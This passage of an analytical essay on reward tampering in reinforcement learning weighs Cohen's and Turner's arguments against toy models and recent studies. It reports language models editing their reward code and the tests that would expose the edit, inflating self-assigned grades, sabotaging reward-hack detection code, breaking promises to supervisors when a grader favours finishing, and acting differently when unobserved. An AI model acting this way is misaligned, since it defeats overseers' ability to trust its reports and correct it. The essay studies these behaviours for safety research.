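Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* studies the same competition with slightly different numbers. The honest solution works 80 per cent of the time and a cheat always works. If the cheat is unlikely enough at the start, the policy learns the honest solution first, then drifts to the cheat with further training. This happens because the expected change in an action's score is proportional to how much better than average the action is and to how often the agent takes it. When the researchers simulated training on small random samples,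 runs that began with identical policies could end with very different ones, depending on what the agent happened to try early.

In Geodesic's model, a policy updated along the exact gradient always reaches the highest reward eventually, so Turner's point about the theorems is partly about how long that takes. A policy that gives tampering any chance at all would eventually learn to tamper, but if tampering requires a long enough sequence of moves, learning it may take far longer than any training run anyone could afford. When a loophole is easy to reach, the policy can learn to exploit it quickly. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* placed language models in games with deliberate loopholes, including one for reward tampering, and the models often learned to exploit them.

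### Learning towards an act without trying it

The table treats tampering as a separate act whose probability stays the same until the agent tries it. In a neural network the actions share parameters, so an update that makes one action more likely also shifts others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for this. Leaving out random noise and a correction factor, it has the form

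change in π(i) = η × π(i) × sum over j of [π(j) × K(i, j) × A(j)]

Here i and j are whole sequences of actions, π is the probability of a sequence, and A(j) is how much better j turned out than average. K(i, j) measures how far learning from j carries over to i. If K(i, j) is positive, success with j makes i more likely, even if the agent has never tried i.

An office assistant that scans documents earns reward by holding sheets of paper up to a camera, which is most of what the tampering test requires. Suppose each round of training on scanning raised the probability of tampering by 1 per cent of its current value. After 1000 rounds, the probability would have grown about 21,000-fold, from one in a million to roughly 2 per cent, even if the agent had never received a forged reward. K can also be negative, so training that rewards careful handling of the camera could make tampering rarer.

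Turner notes a similar effect in how agents generalise. An animal that already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can easily learn to run from large furry animals in general, because the update builds on its existing response to wolves. The same applies to an agent that already considers what its scorer is checking. If the habit increases reward on one task, training may spread it to tasks where the agent has never used it.

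*Physics of RL* gives a mathematical toy model of when this would matter. A policy doesn't have to represent reward, since in the extreme case it could memorise a table of good actions for every training task. But a habit that works on one task may not help much with the next, while reasoning about what earns reward could help with all of them.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each update on a task strengthens a habit specific to that task by 1 unit and strengthens reasoning about reward by 0.1 units on every task. After one update on each of 5 tasks, each habit has gained 1 unit and reasoning about reward has gained 0.5, but after one update on each of 100 tasks, the reasoning has gained 10 units and each habit still only 1. In the toy model, enough variety can make up for a very low initial rate of such reasoning, as long as the reasoning gives an advantage and carries over between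 tasks at least as well as the specific skills do.

Those conditions could easily fail. If reasoning about reward only adds extra steps before the agent does the task, training may remove it. The model also assumes that getting better at doing a task directly does not help an agent that reasons about reward, an assumption its author thinks is probably unrealistic. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common, which should help replace assumptions like these with data.

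Varied training is therefore a reason to doubt that an advanced agent would never think about its reward. A policy trained for one narrow job may have no use for the concept of reward, but the agents that worry Cohen would have to do many jobs, and their developers would probably train them on many.

### Branwen's objection

The writer Gwern Branwen objected that Turner had left out the most important case, agents that plan and search. Branwen expects capable agents to do this, as people do, and sees simple policy gradients mainly as a first step towards such agents. If Branwen is right, an argument about policies that merely repeat what worked is of limited use.

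Branwen and Turner disagreed about whether AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, pursues reward. Its network estimates how good a position is, and a search procedure looks ahead through possible moves. Turner argued that the search relies on estimates the network learned from past rewards. He would agree that the system pursues reward if most of its skill came from searching over the reward signal directly, but he thinks it doesn't. Branwen answered that, with enough search, the actual results of games outweigh any errors in the network's estimates, so the system as a whole pursues reward. When it is ahead, it will give up pieces or territory to make victory safer, because its reward depends on winning, not the margin.

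Branwen has the stronger argument about search, since more search does bring the program's play closer to whatever wins. But AlphaZero searches inside a model that contains only the game, so, like Cohen's chess program, it can aim only to win without ever considering the proximal model. Cohen's question arises only for planners whose model also includes the reward channel.

Branwen also argued that the distinction between the two kinds of training is not sharp, because policy gradients can produce a policy that plans, or one that uses memory to learn within a task from the rewards it receives. There is now direct evidence of planning.

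### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays on an 8 by 8 board with four boxes. Its network is recurrent, meaning it carries information forward from step to step, and it processes each position three times before the agent moves. The agent learned from 250 million moves, and nobody gave it a model of the game to plan with.

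They first looked for plans in the network's activity. For each square of the board, they trained a simple classifier (a linear probe) to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if it ever did. Another set of probes predicted which way the agent would next push a box off the square. These probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, so the network's activity held information about the agent's future moves that was hard to read off the position.

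The predicted moves formed routes from boxes to targets. The network seemed to extend several routes at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and to replace a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, its plans became more accurate.

Then they changed the agent's plans by editing the network's activity. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. Their edits made the network represent the short route as one the agent would never use and the start of the long route as the way to go. Depending on which of the network's three layers they edited, the agent took the long route itself in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts and pushed a box along it in 56 to 81 per cent. With edits of similar size in random directions, the rates were 28 to 34 per cent and 4 to 32 per cent, respectively.

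The experiment is strong evidence that model-free training can produce planning, because the edits changed what the agent did next. It's no longer safe to assume that a policy trained this way only reacts. But the researchers probed for future moves and pushes, not for a representation of where reward comes from, and the plans they found connect boxes to targets. The agent would have had little use for such a representation, because it sees walls, boxes and targets, and nothing it can do on the board would affect the computer that keeps the score.

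### What a general agent must know

A mathematical result applies to agents in richer worlds. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, whatever its design and training. They define a world model as the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state.

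The proof uses the agent's choices to recover these probabilities. Suppose pressing a button brings a lift with some unknown probability. Someone asks the agent to press it 100 times and achieve either of two results, that the lift comes at most k times or that it comes more than k times. The agent has to commit to one of them with its first action. If the true probability is 0.3, a competent agent will bet on "more than k" when k is well below 30 and on "at most k" when k is well above 30. The k at which it switches therefore reveals the probability, even to someone who can't look inside the agent.

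Let P be the true probability and n the greatest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence. Let δ be its failure rate, so that it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. The error in the extracted probability is then at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For P = 0.5, n = 1000 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.024. For an outcome with a probability of 0.001, the limit is about 0.0015. This is larger than the probability, so the agent could treat the outcome as impossible and still be within the limit. For example, it might know well how putting a sheet of paper in front of a camera affects the camera, but not know that there is a small chance an operator will look round while the paper is there.

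Richens and colleagues also tried the method on an agent in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the extracted model was still accurate on average and improved as the agent learned to handle longer goals. They prove that the method can't work for agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action, since such an agent can be optimal without its behaviour revealing anything about these probabilities.

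The theorem makes it unlikely that a very general agent would fail to understand its reward channel. If it can achieve a wide range of goals involving the camera and the memory cell, its policy must contain the information that a 1 in front of the camera puts a 1 in the cell. This covers the half of the proximal model that predicts which number will arrive, but not the claim that the number is worth having. Richens and colleagues define the environment without a reward function, so their result can't show that an agent connects the cell with its own reward. They also say the result establishes only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

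*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their world. The word "model" may imply little here, because an agent can achieve the goals in the proof by making one informed choice at the start and then moving about at random, without ever noticing that it has succeeded.

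The extension also depends on stating the goals in terms of the world's real states. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concern only what the agent observes, an agent can be optimal without knowing the world behind its observations. An agent that has only had to produce good camera readings might be excellent at its job without having a model in which the box and the camera are separate things. It couldn't tell the distal and proximal models apart, so it wouldn't compare them.

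### Three ways of leaving the paper alone

An agent that never represents the two models has not refused to test them. A Sokoban-playing agent, for example, has no notion of a scorekeeper, so it isn't refusing to bribe one. Assumption 1 fails for an agent like this.

An agent can also represent the models without caring which is true. If asked, it might correctly predict that a sheet of paper would change its reward, but its choice of actions doesn't depend on that prediction. Most drivers know that someone could tamper with a car's mileage counter, but this doesn't affect where they drive. Assumption 1 holds for this agent, but the test result would have no value to it.

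An agent refuses the test only if it considers it and decides against it. The monk does this, and so does Turner's robot when it thinks about pressing its own button. An agent that refuses has reasons, and it can change its mind when those reasons change. The monk might change his mind if he were assured that the drug would leave his values untouched, but that assurance would make no difference to an agent that had never thought of the drug.

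These differences matter if tampering ever happens by accident. Suppose a sheet of paper with a 1 on it slips in front of the camera while the agent is tidying a desk. The policy-gradient update then strengthens whatever the agent was doing, regardless of what the agent thinks about cameras. An agent unaware of the danger would do nothing to prevent a second accident, but one that had decided against tampering might keep loose paper away from the lens or ask someone to remove the reward from the training record.

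A developer can't tell from reward during honest work which of these agents training has produced. Geodesic illustrates this with a model of two motives that lead to the same actions in training. Runs that began with different mixtures of the motives had identical success rates throughout training but behaved differently in new situations.

A developer could learn more by looking inside the policy, as Bush and colleagues did with the boxes. The developer would search for a representation of what the reward depends on, edit it so that tampering appeared to bring more reward or less risk, and watch whether the agent's behaviour changed. If the developer found no such representation, the agent might never have considered the question, although the probe could also have missed it. If the developer found one but editing it didn't change the agent's behaviour, the agent probably understood tampering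 and didn't care about it.

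## A player with fifty tries at each new game: whether competence requires the test

Cohen argues that some tasks require a capable agent to think about reward, and this is his main answer to the claim that it need not. He grants that a chess program can collect plenty of reward just by trying to win. But suppose an agent faces a long series of unfamiliar video games and plays each one fifty times before moving on. Cohen told Hear This Idea that the agent can get above a certain level only by using the first few plays of each game to form and test hypotheses about what brings reward. It can then spend the remaining plays collecting it.

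Suppose each game contains ten objects, one of which wins the play when touched, and the player has time to touch only one object per play. Over 50 plays, a player that picks at random every time wins 5 on average. A player that tries each object in turn until one wins, then keeps touching that one, wins 45.5 on average. With a single play per game, both would win one time in ten, so treating each result as evidence helps only because the game is repeated.

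### Where "success" becomes "reward"

Cohen put this case to his critics on Twitter in 2022 and asked how they would describe competent behaviour in the first play of a new game, if not as testing models of where reward comes from. One critic replied that the agent would do what people do, which is to start with expectations about what counts as success and how to make progress, then adjust them to the game. Cohen answered that if reward is the measure of success, looking for what causes success and doing it is the same as looking for what causes reward and doing it. He added that an agent that had found this strategy useful in games would at least consider it elsewhere, and would discover that it works there too.

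The whole argument has five steps:

1. An agent with fifty plays of an unfamiliar game does well only if it learns from the early plays what makes a play succeed.
2. It learns this from something it observes, such as a score.
3. The score measures success, so an agent looking for the causes of success is looking for the causes of reward.
4. An agent that does this in games will do it in other settings.
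5. In the real world, the causes of reward include the reward channel, so the agent will test that too.

Steps 1 and 2 are hard to deny, but step 3 replaces "success" with "reward". In the ten-object game, the player only needs hypotheses about objects in the game. It has to find out whether the lamp or the door wins, but it doesn't need to find out whether the points come from touching the door or from the wire that reports the touch. The player is comparing one distal model with another, whereas a tampering test compares the distal model with the proximal one.

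How to run faster and how to get a lower time on the stopwatch are different questions, because a runner could also get a lower time by having someone stop the watch early. They have the same answers only if nobody can interfere with the watch. Step 3 is therefore harmless in a game whose score the player can't tamper with, but step 5 relies on step 3 in a setting where the answers differ.

The two questions are the same for an agent whose only idea of success is that a certain number goes up, so Cohen's substitution is exact for that agent. But an agent can be good at new games without having this as its only idea of success.

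Cohen accepts that experience of earlier games helps. He told Hear This Idea that one hypothesis will sometimes be clearly better than all the others because the player knows how video games work, and one of the hosts suggested that a shiny, round, yellow thing is probably a coin. But Cohen says such expectations will sometimes not be enough, and the player will then have to test. That seems right about the rules of games, which vary much more than the way the score depends on play. A player that has met ten thousand games, and never one in which interfering with the score was worthwhile, has some evidence about that too. Its expectations might settle whether to interfere with the score while leaving every question about lamps and doors open.

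A player might also pursue the score for some further reason. The commenter who proposed the monk suggested competitiveness or a strange obsession with virtual points. As before, the reason starts to matter once the player can forge the score. Someone obsessed with virtual points might be delighted with forged ones, but a competitive player wouldn't have beaten anyone by forging a score.

### The player who only wants to play well

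Another commenter used Cohen's conclusion against his premise. If a sufficiently capable reward maximiser interferes with its reward, it will not get high scores in many games. A less capable one will lose to a better player that wants to play well. So the best video game players are not reward maximisers, and being good at new games can't be the same as maximising reward.

Suppose two agents each need five tries to learn a game and score nothing on those tries. After that, one of them plays well and earns 0.9 per try. The other has found a way to overwrite its score, so it stops playing and receives 1 per try. A third agent learns the game equally fast but wastes three tries looking for a way to overwrite its score, which it can't access.

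| Agent | Points earned in the game | Reward received |
|---|---|---|
| Plays well | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| Overwrites the score | 0 | 45 |
| Looks for a way to overwrite it and fails | 37.8 | 37.8 |

Anyone watching the games would say that the first agent was the best player, but a training procedure that uses only the reward received would favour the second. The commenter is right that playing well and maximising received reward are different things, but training still wouldn't favour the honest player if tampering is possible during training. If tampering is impossible, training favours the honest player over the third agent, which uses up plays looking for a way to tamper. In that case, the fifty-play setting selects against the test that Cohen expects it to teach.

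Cohen replied that his claim about successful policies was hardly an assumption, because it only defined what it means to "entertain" a model and to pick actions "to" maximise something. He asked why an agent that masters sufficiently varied games shouldn't be described as aiming to maximise predicted reward. The commenter answered that defining key words is an important function of assumptions.

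The commenter also considered a version in which the player maximises a "latent" reward, meaning how well it is really doing, which the score only measures. That description fits the honest player, but it is then unclear what interfering with the reward would mean, since changing the number on the screen doesn't change how well anyone played. Cohen can define reward broadly enough that every good player maximises it, or narrowly enough that a reward maximiser would tamper, but the argument needs one definition that does both.

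### Evidence that an agent can forge

In the interview, Cohen tried to avoid the word "reward". An agent moving through a series of games must receive some observations that it treats as evidence about what it should be doing, or it couldn't learn what to do in each new game. Those observations reach it through some physical process, which it can interfere with whether or not anyone calls the observations reward.

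He gave the example of an assistant whose user occasionally says "perfect, that's great". The assistant might be convinced that its goal is to hear such phrases and never consider any other. It would still need to keep listening to learn what earns them, so it could still intervene in what its microphone picks up. He thinks an agent that watches the score at the bottom of a Mario game would likewise try interfering with its view of the score. It would then learn whether its goal was the score itself or the things that normally raise it.

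This is a better argument than the one about success and reward, because it applies even to agents that know nothing about reward. It shows that any agent that learns its goal as it goes along will probably have an opportunity to tamper, but not that it will have a motive. A detective who treats fingerprints as evidence could easily plant some, but that wouldn't reveal who committed the crime. The same is true of an agent that holds the hypothesis that forged readings are void, as in the earlier examples of the chess program and the office assistant.

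The assistant that only wants to hear praise has a motive, but Cohen builds this in by assuming that it considers no other goal. Whether training on many games would produce an agent like the assistant or one like the detective is an empirical question.

### Agents that learn within a game

Experiments have confirmed the first part of Cohen's argument. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) used a policy-gradient method to train a recurrent network on a large number of random tasks. At each step the network received its latest reward, its last action, its current observation and whether the episode had ended. It kept its memory across all its attempts at one task, then reset it before the next. Training maximised the total reward over all the attempts, not the reward from each one separately. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this makes exploration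 necessary even though no one specifies it, because what the agent discovers early raises its later rewards.

In one test, each task was a small random world with ten states and five actions, and the agent had to learn where each move led and which moves earned the most points. With fifty episodes in each world, it collected 936.1 points on average, compared with 930.7 for the best of several human-designed algorithms and 499.7 for random moves. But with a hundred episodes, it collected 1913.7, while the best of these algorithms collected 1973.9. The agent also played rows of slot machines with unknown odds, a modern form of Thompson's problem of the two treatments. With ten machines and a hundred pulls, it won 83.5 times on average, compared with 76.7 for a method Thompson proposed in 1933.

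The same approach worked in mazes seen from a first-person view. The agent took an average of 52.4 steps to reach the target on its first successful attempts and 39.1 on the second, although it sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again.

These results count against a simple reading of the previous section, in which reward changes the policy only during training and the policy contains no record of it. Here the researchers gave the policy its reward as an input, and it learned to use that information while acting. In the random worlds and the slot machines, reward was also the agent's only clue to what it should do, which is close to what Cohen described.

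Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, scaled up the approach at DeepMind with an agent called AdA. It moved around a simulated 3D world in which objects changed or vanished when they came together, under rules the researchers could hide. Each attempt lasted 10 to 40 seconds. In one task, combining the wrong pair of objects led to a dead end. AdA tried different combinations in its early attempts and, once it had found the right one, carried it out faster and more reliably. It improved with further attempts on more than 80 per cent of the new tasks in the main test. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players.

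AdA's first version stopped improving after about 13 attempts. When Bauer and colleagues trained it on up to 24 attempts per task and gave it a longer memory, it could keep adapting for more than half an hour, close to Cohen's fifty plays. But AdA is weaker evidence than *RL²*, partly because its training algorithm also learned to predict rewards a few steps ahead, so it was not strictly model-free. AdA also received a description of its goal in every task, so it had to discover how the world worked but not what counted as success.

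Language models can learn to explore in the same way. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a policy-gradient method to train an 8-billion-parameter model on five games, including Minesweeper and Wordle, with three attempts at each. They then tested it on mazes and the code-breaking game Mastermind, which were not part of this training.

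| Success rate on the third attempt | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 22% | 27% |
| Trained on single attempts | 45% | 21% |
| Trained on three attempts | 55% | 59% |

After failing its first attempt at a maze, the model trained on three attempts visited an average of 4.69 new places on its second, compared with 1.64 before training. The model trained on single attempts visited 4.11, so training on repeated attempts increased exploration only modestly. It made a much larger difference in Mastermind, where each guess has to build on the results of earlier ones. As with AdA, the model was given its goal at the start.

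### Games that don't state their goal

The closest match to Cohen's scenario is a set of games in which players have to discover the goal as well as the rules. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes short puzzle games that come with no instructions and require only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can collide. *Sensi* (2026) notes that the agent receives a score and a status, such as "win" or "game over", after each action, so it does get evidence about its goal through a channel.

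People could solve every game, but in March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) reports that by October researchers had achieved strong results on the public games by improving the harness, the software that controls what a model observes, what it remembers and which tools it can use. *DiG-bench* (2026) adapted five of the public games to text, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five without being given the rules. There is now evidence that an AI system can work out for itself how to win an unfamiliar game.

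These scores don't measure how carefully a system tests its ideas. Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Guessing Without Momentum*, looked at this in a smaller language model. In one of the games, a goal opens only when a figure called the key matches it, and stepping on a white plus turns the key. The model stepped on the plus, saw a flash and decided that it had collected the plus. It then walked to the goal in seven moves and passed the level. The goal would have opened either way, so the model couldn't tell from its success whether it had collected the plus or turned the key. It realised only later that it had never collected the plus.

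In 9 of 18 human sessions, by contrast, the player turned the key again before entering the goal. In the example that Aioanei and colleagues describe in detail, this undid the match and let the player see again what the plus does. The model turned the key again in one of four comparable plays.

The model on its way to the goal was in the same position as an agent doing honest work in front of the box. It had two explanations that fit everything it had seen, a route to success that worked under both, and an easy test that could separate them. It succeeded without running the test. A competent agent must settle the differences between hypotheses that affect how well it does, but it can leave other differences unresolved until they start to matter.

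Cohen could reply that this model is weak and that its habits hurt its later play. In four other plays of the game, the model got no further than levels 4 to 6, while six of seven people finished all seven levels. But when Aioanei and colleagues trained the model to check its rules much more often, it completed fewer new levels in the same time. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) found that language-model agents that keep a record of past experience explore less repetitively but sometimes skip checks that the current task needs. An ideal agent would run exactly the tests worth running, but these agents err by testing both too much and too little, so their results don't support a prediction that more capable agents will simply test more.

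### From the rules of the game to the source of the score

The evidence supports steps 1 and 2 well. Training can produce agents that explore unfamiliar games, treat reward or a score as evidence and adapt within a few attempts, and some current models can do this without a stated goal. The evidence gives no direct support to step 5. None of these studies reports an agent testing its reward channel, but none was designed to give an agent the chance. The moves available in a maze or a puzzle game change what happens in the game, and the score depends on that, so an agent that wanted to tamper could have produced the same results as one that would never consider it.

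Training on games where tampering sometimes pays could extend an agent's habit of testing rules to the reward channel. Duan and colleagues point out that the choice of training tasks sets the prior that the agent learns. An agent trained only on games where it cannot interfere with the score learns that interfering is never worth trying. This bias against the proximal model can be very strong, and it does not depend on how many bits the model takes to describe.

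A small share of exceptions would be enough to remove the bias. Suppose, as in the opening example, that honest play earns 0.6 per play and that tampering earns 1 in games where it works and 0 in the others, but that each game lasts fifty plays instead of a thousand steps. If the agent can't tell the games apart in advance, the policy that collects the most reward tries tampering in every new game if it works in more than about 2.9 per cent of them. If a test takes only a tenth of a play, the threshold falls to about 0.3 per cent. A developer who trains an agent on a thousand different games, and leaves an exploitable bug in the scoring of a few of them, could be close to that threshold without knowing it.

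Even then, the agent would have to learn something general. AdA failed a task that people could solve, which required using one object as a tool to move another, and Bauer and colleagues note that such situations were extremely rare in its training. An agent that has learned to exploit one kind of faulty scoreboard may likewise fail when given a camera and a sheet of paper. It would need to have learned to investigate how its score reaches it, which is more likely if its training included many kinds of fault.

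Imagined experience could take the place of real exceptions. When the hosts of Hear This Idea objected that evolution selected people for having descendants without making them care much about it, Cohen replied that evolution can learn only from what happens. Sperm banks are too recent for evolution to have adapted people to them, but a training algorithm with a good model of the world can imagine a world with sperm banks and adjust the policy to do well there. By the same reasoning, it could imagine a sheet of paper in front of the camera, predict a reward of 1 and train the policy to hold up the paper, even if no agent had ever done so. This is probably Cohen's best reason for expecting competence at games to extend to the reward channel. It applies only if the algorithm's model includes the channel and the algorithm counts the imagined 1 as a gain.

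An agent might also test the channel out of curiosity. Aioanei and colleagues suggest that a drive to understand may explain why people went back to turn the key again, though they stress that the recordings can't establish a motive. An agent that had picked up such a drive might hold up the paper to see what happens, even if doing so wouldn't raise its expected reward. What it did next would depend on its goal, as with the agents that Hibbard expected to experiment with a delusion box and then leave it alone.

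Researchers could test most of this directly. They could train several agents on many games, with fifty plays of each. One agent would be able to alter its score in none of the games, another in 1 per cent and a third in 10 per cent. All of them would then play new games in which the score reaches them by an unfamiliar route. Half of the agents could also receive a plain description of the goal. If only the agents without a description used the new route to alter their scores, that would suggest they had treated the score as the goal because they had no better indication of what the goal was. If the agents with a description did so too, knowing the goal would not have been enough to prevent tampering.

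## Language models given openings to tamper or to please the grader

A language model has probably encountered the question of whether tampering pays in its pretraining text, before anyone trains it with reward. If it still doesn't tamper with its reward channel, the more likely explanations are its goals and its beliefs about its grader, the process that scores its output. In coding tasks, the grader is usually a program that runs the model's code against unit tests, which are small checks that each pass or fail.

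### From flattery to editing the reward code

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious misbehaviour. In early tasks, the model could earn reward by agreeing with a user's politics or flattering a user's work. In a later one, it could do so by altering a checklist so that unfinished jobs looked finished. They then tested the model on a task in which it could read and edit the code that computed its own reward. Training never included this task, so any tampering had to come from what the model had learned on the others.

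A model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful never edited the reward code in 100,000 trials. The model that had gone through the whole series edited it 45 times in 32,768 trials, about once in 730, and in 7 of those cases it also altered the tests that might have exposed the edit. Turner gives a lower count, 8 in about 33,000. After Denison and colleagues retrained the model not to misbehave in the early tasks, it tampered less often but didn't stop. Mixing harmlessness training into the series didn't prevent tampering either.

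The earlier tasks clearly made the model more likely to tamper, although none of them involved reward code. Training on flattery and checklists moved it slightly towards an act it had never tried, because learning spreads between actions that share parameters. But an agent that wanted reward above all would have found the file an ideal chance to tamper. The model could read the code, so it didn't need to test whether tampering would work, and Turner points out that the reward function was visibly broken. The model still didn't tamper in more than 99.8 per cent of trials, which a weak habit explains better than a settled desire for reward.

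Even a weak tendency to tamper matters if training rewards it. At a rate of one in 730 episodes, a run of 100,000 would contain about 137 acts of tampering, and each success would make the next more likely. Africa and Ting proved that self-grading models can gain by tampering and also tested this experimentally. Models whose own grades set their reward inflated those grades without a matching gain in accuracy, especially on ambiguous tasks such as summarising. Models whose self-assigned grades did not affect their reward did not inflate them. The models whose grades set their reward could inflate them from the first episode, so training reinforced the behaviour without the models needing to test deliberately whether it worked.

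### Cheating in production training

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking, or earning high reward in ways the designers didn't intend. They trained a model on documents describing ways to cheat at programming tests, such as making the program exit and report success before the tests could fail. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to these tricks.

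The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in ways that no task had rewarded. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in about 12 per cent of attempts. Standard safety training with chat-like prompts fixed its behaviour in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

Changing the wording of the training prompt had a larger effect. When the prompt told the model that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, the model kept cheating, but most of its misbehaviour elsewhere disappeared. Jan Dubiński and colleagues, in *Conditional Misalignment* (2026), later found that common remedies of this sort can hide the problem, because the model may still misbehave when given particular cues.

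The model in this study used openings that its documents had described, so it wasn't testing where its reward came from. The study is most relevant to the monk, whose refusal assumes that taking the drug would change him. Repeated cheating did change this model, well beyond the tasks in which it cheated. But how much it changed depended on how the prompt presented the cheating, even though cheating still earned reward. Similarly, a monk may keep his vocation after taking morphine on a surgeon's orders, but might lose it if he stole the drug. An agent that understood this could accept a tampering test that its operators had approved but refuse to run the same test in secret.

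Language models are capable of foreseeing such a change, as the monk's reply requires, though a given model might not. In other experiments, they have sometimes acted to stop retraining from changing their goals.

### Whether reward hacking makes reward the target

Turner argued in 2025 that none of this cheating refutes his view of reward, because "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behaviour. One is reward optimisation, in which a system tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting its reward function. The other is specification gaming, in which a system finds an unintended solution that scores well, such as hard-coding the expected answers to unit tests. Turner thinks nearly all the cheating seen in language models is specification gaming.

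Cohen built his magic box to exclude specification gaming, so he should accept the distinction between gaming and tampering. A model that hard-codes an answer leaves the grader running as its designers built it. The model has found an easy way to raise the number on a badly designed box, and the camera still shows the number that the box displays.

Turner also doesn't think a model's written reasoning is enough to establish its motive. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well. It may be repeating what it has read about AI systems, or it may want reward as a means to something else. The model counts against his original claim only if it wants reward for its own sake.

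Turner has said he would change his mind if ordinary reinforcement learning produced a system that chose reward over the task in more than 70 per cent of cases, across varied tasks. The system could not have been told to maximise reward or trained on examples of doing so. It would also have to act on the reward signal itself, by tampering with it or by deceiving whoever assigns it. Denison's model, at about 0.14 per cent, is far below that threshold. Turner predicts that ordinary training won't produce such a system, although he now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did in 2022.

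This standard is fair for Turner's claim, but it would miss an agent that matters to Cohen. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates reward hacking from reward-seeking, which he defines as actively reasoning about what would earn high reward and acting on it. The boat that circled for bonus items was reward hacking, but it wasn't reward-seeking because it had no concept of a grader. In another of his examples, a model sees that it could hard-code its answers but does the work properly because it reasons that a grader would probably catch it. This model is seeking reward and would behave differently if it thought nobody was checking, but on Turner's standard it looks the same as a model that cares about the work. In Cohen's terms, assumption 4 currently fails for this agent because testing whether tampering works would probably lose it reward.

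To tell the two apart, someone has to change what the model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour follows.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this with intermediate versions of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This definition is broader than Turner's reward optimisation, since a model can be reward-seeking without tampering with the reward signal.

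Putting the belief in the prompt works badly because a capable model may doubt it or take it for a test. One model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that, which makes its loyalty to users hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained each model on invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides, that described what the grader or some other party wanted. Each set of beliefs took roughly 4,600 documents. The documents described only preferences and never showed a model acting on them, so the model being trained had no behaviour to copy.

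Most of the preferences concerned trivial matters of Python style, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a one-line expression called a comprehension. An early version of the experiment failed, in which the documents covered one party at a time. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that EU law favoured comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, so it wrote comprehensions. A model that served its users could similarly follow the grader's preferences by assuming that users shared them.

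The final version sets two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops, and the other copy learns the reverse. The measure is

gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users don't) − (rate when users want them and the grader doesn't)

The gap would be 100 percentage points for a model that always obeyed the grader and −100 for one that always obeyed users. Højmark and colleagues mostly apply the same idea to the logarithm of the odds, so that they can compare features with different starting rates.

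Højmark and colleagues checked the method on versions of gpt-oss-120b, a model with public weights, that they had trained to please a known party, either the grader or users. On short Python problems, the method showed the version trained to please the grader favouring it over users by 81 points. It also correctly showed the version trained to please users favouring them on those problems, but showed that version leaning slightly towards the grader on the other three sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the version's training, and there is some support for that explanation because the unmodified model already favoured the grader. A bias towards the grader in the method itself would still be a problem for any single measurement, but less so for comparisons between earlier and later versions of one model.

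### Earlier and later versions of o3

The researchers took four saved checkpoints from a training run that targeted only capabilities, with no safety training. For each checkpoint, they compared every pair among four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and EU law, which served as a control because a coding model has little reason to care about it. The six pairs, each with three style choices and two directions, gave 36 retrained models per checkpoint, and the researchers tested these models on 14 sets of coding tasks.

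The gap in the grader's favour was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first in every pairing that included the grader. In the other pairings, the gap stayed flat or changed much less, so later checkpoints had not simply become more obedient to whatever party the documents described. These results don't quite rule out that later checkpoints remembered the documents better, which would enlarge an existing lean towards the grader and leave a gap near zero unchanged. Højmark and colleagues separately examined better memory and the longer reasoning of later checkpoints, and concluded that neither accounts for the rise. The rise was strong on two of the four main sets of tasks and uneven on the other two.

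A second experiment gave the model a more important choice than one about quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then found that it could finish its coding task only with that tool. Some copies had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while others had learned the reverse.

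| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader said to reward finishing | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

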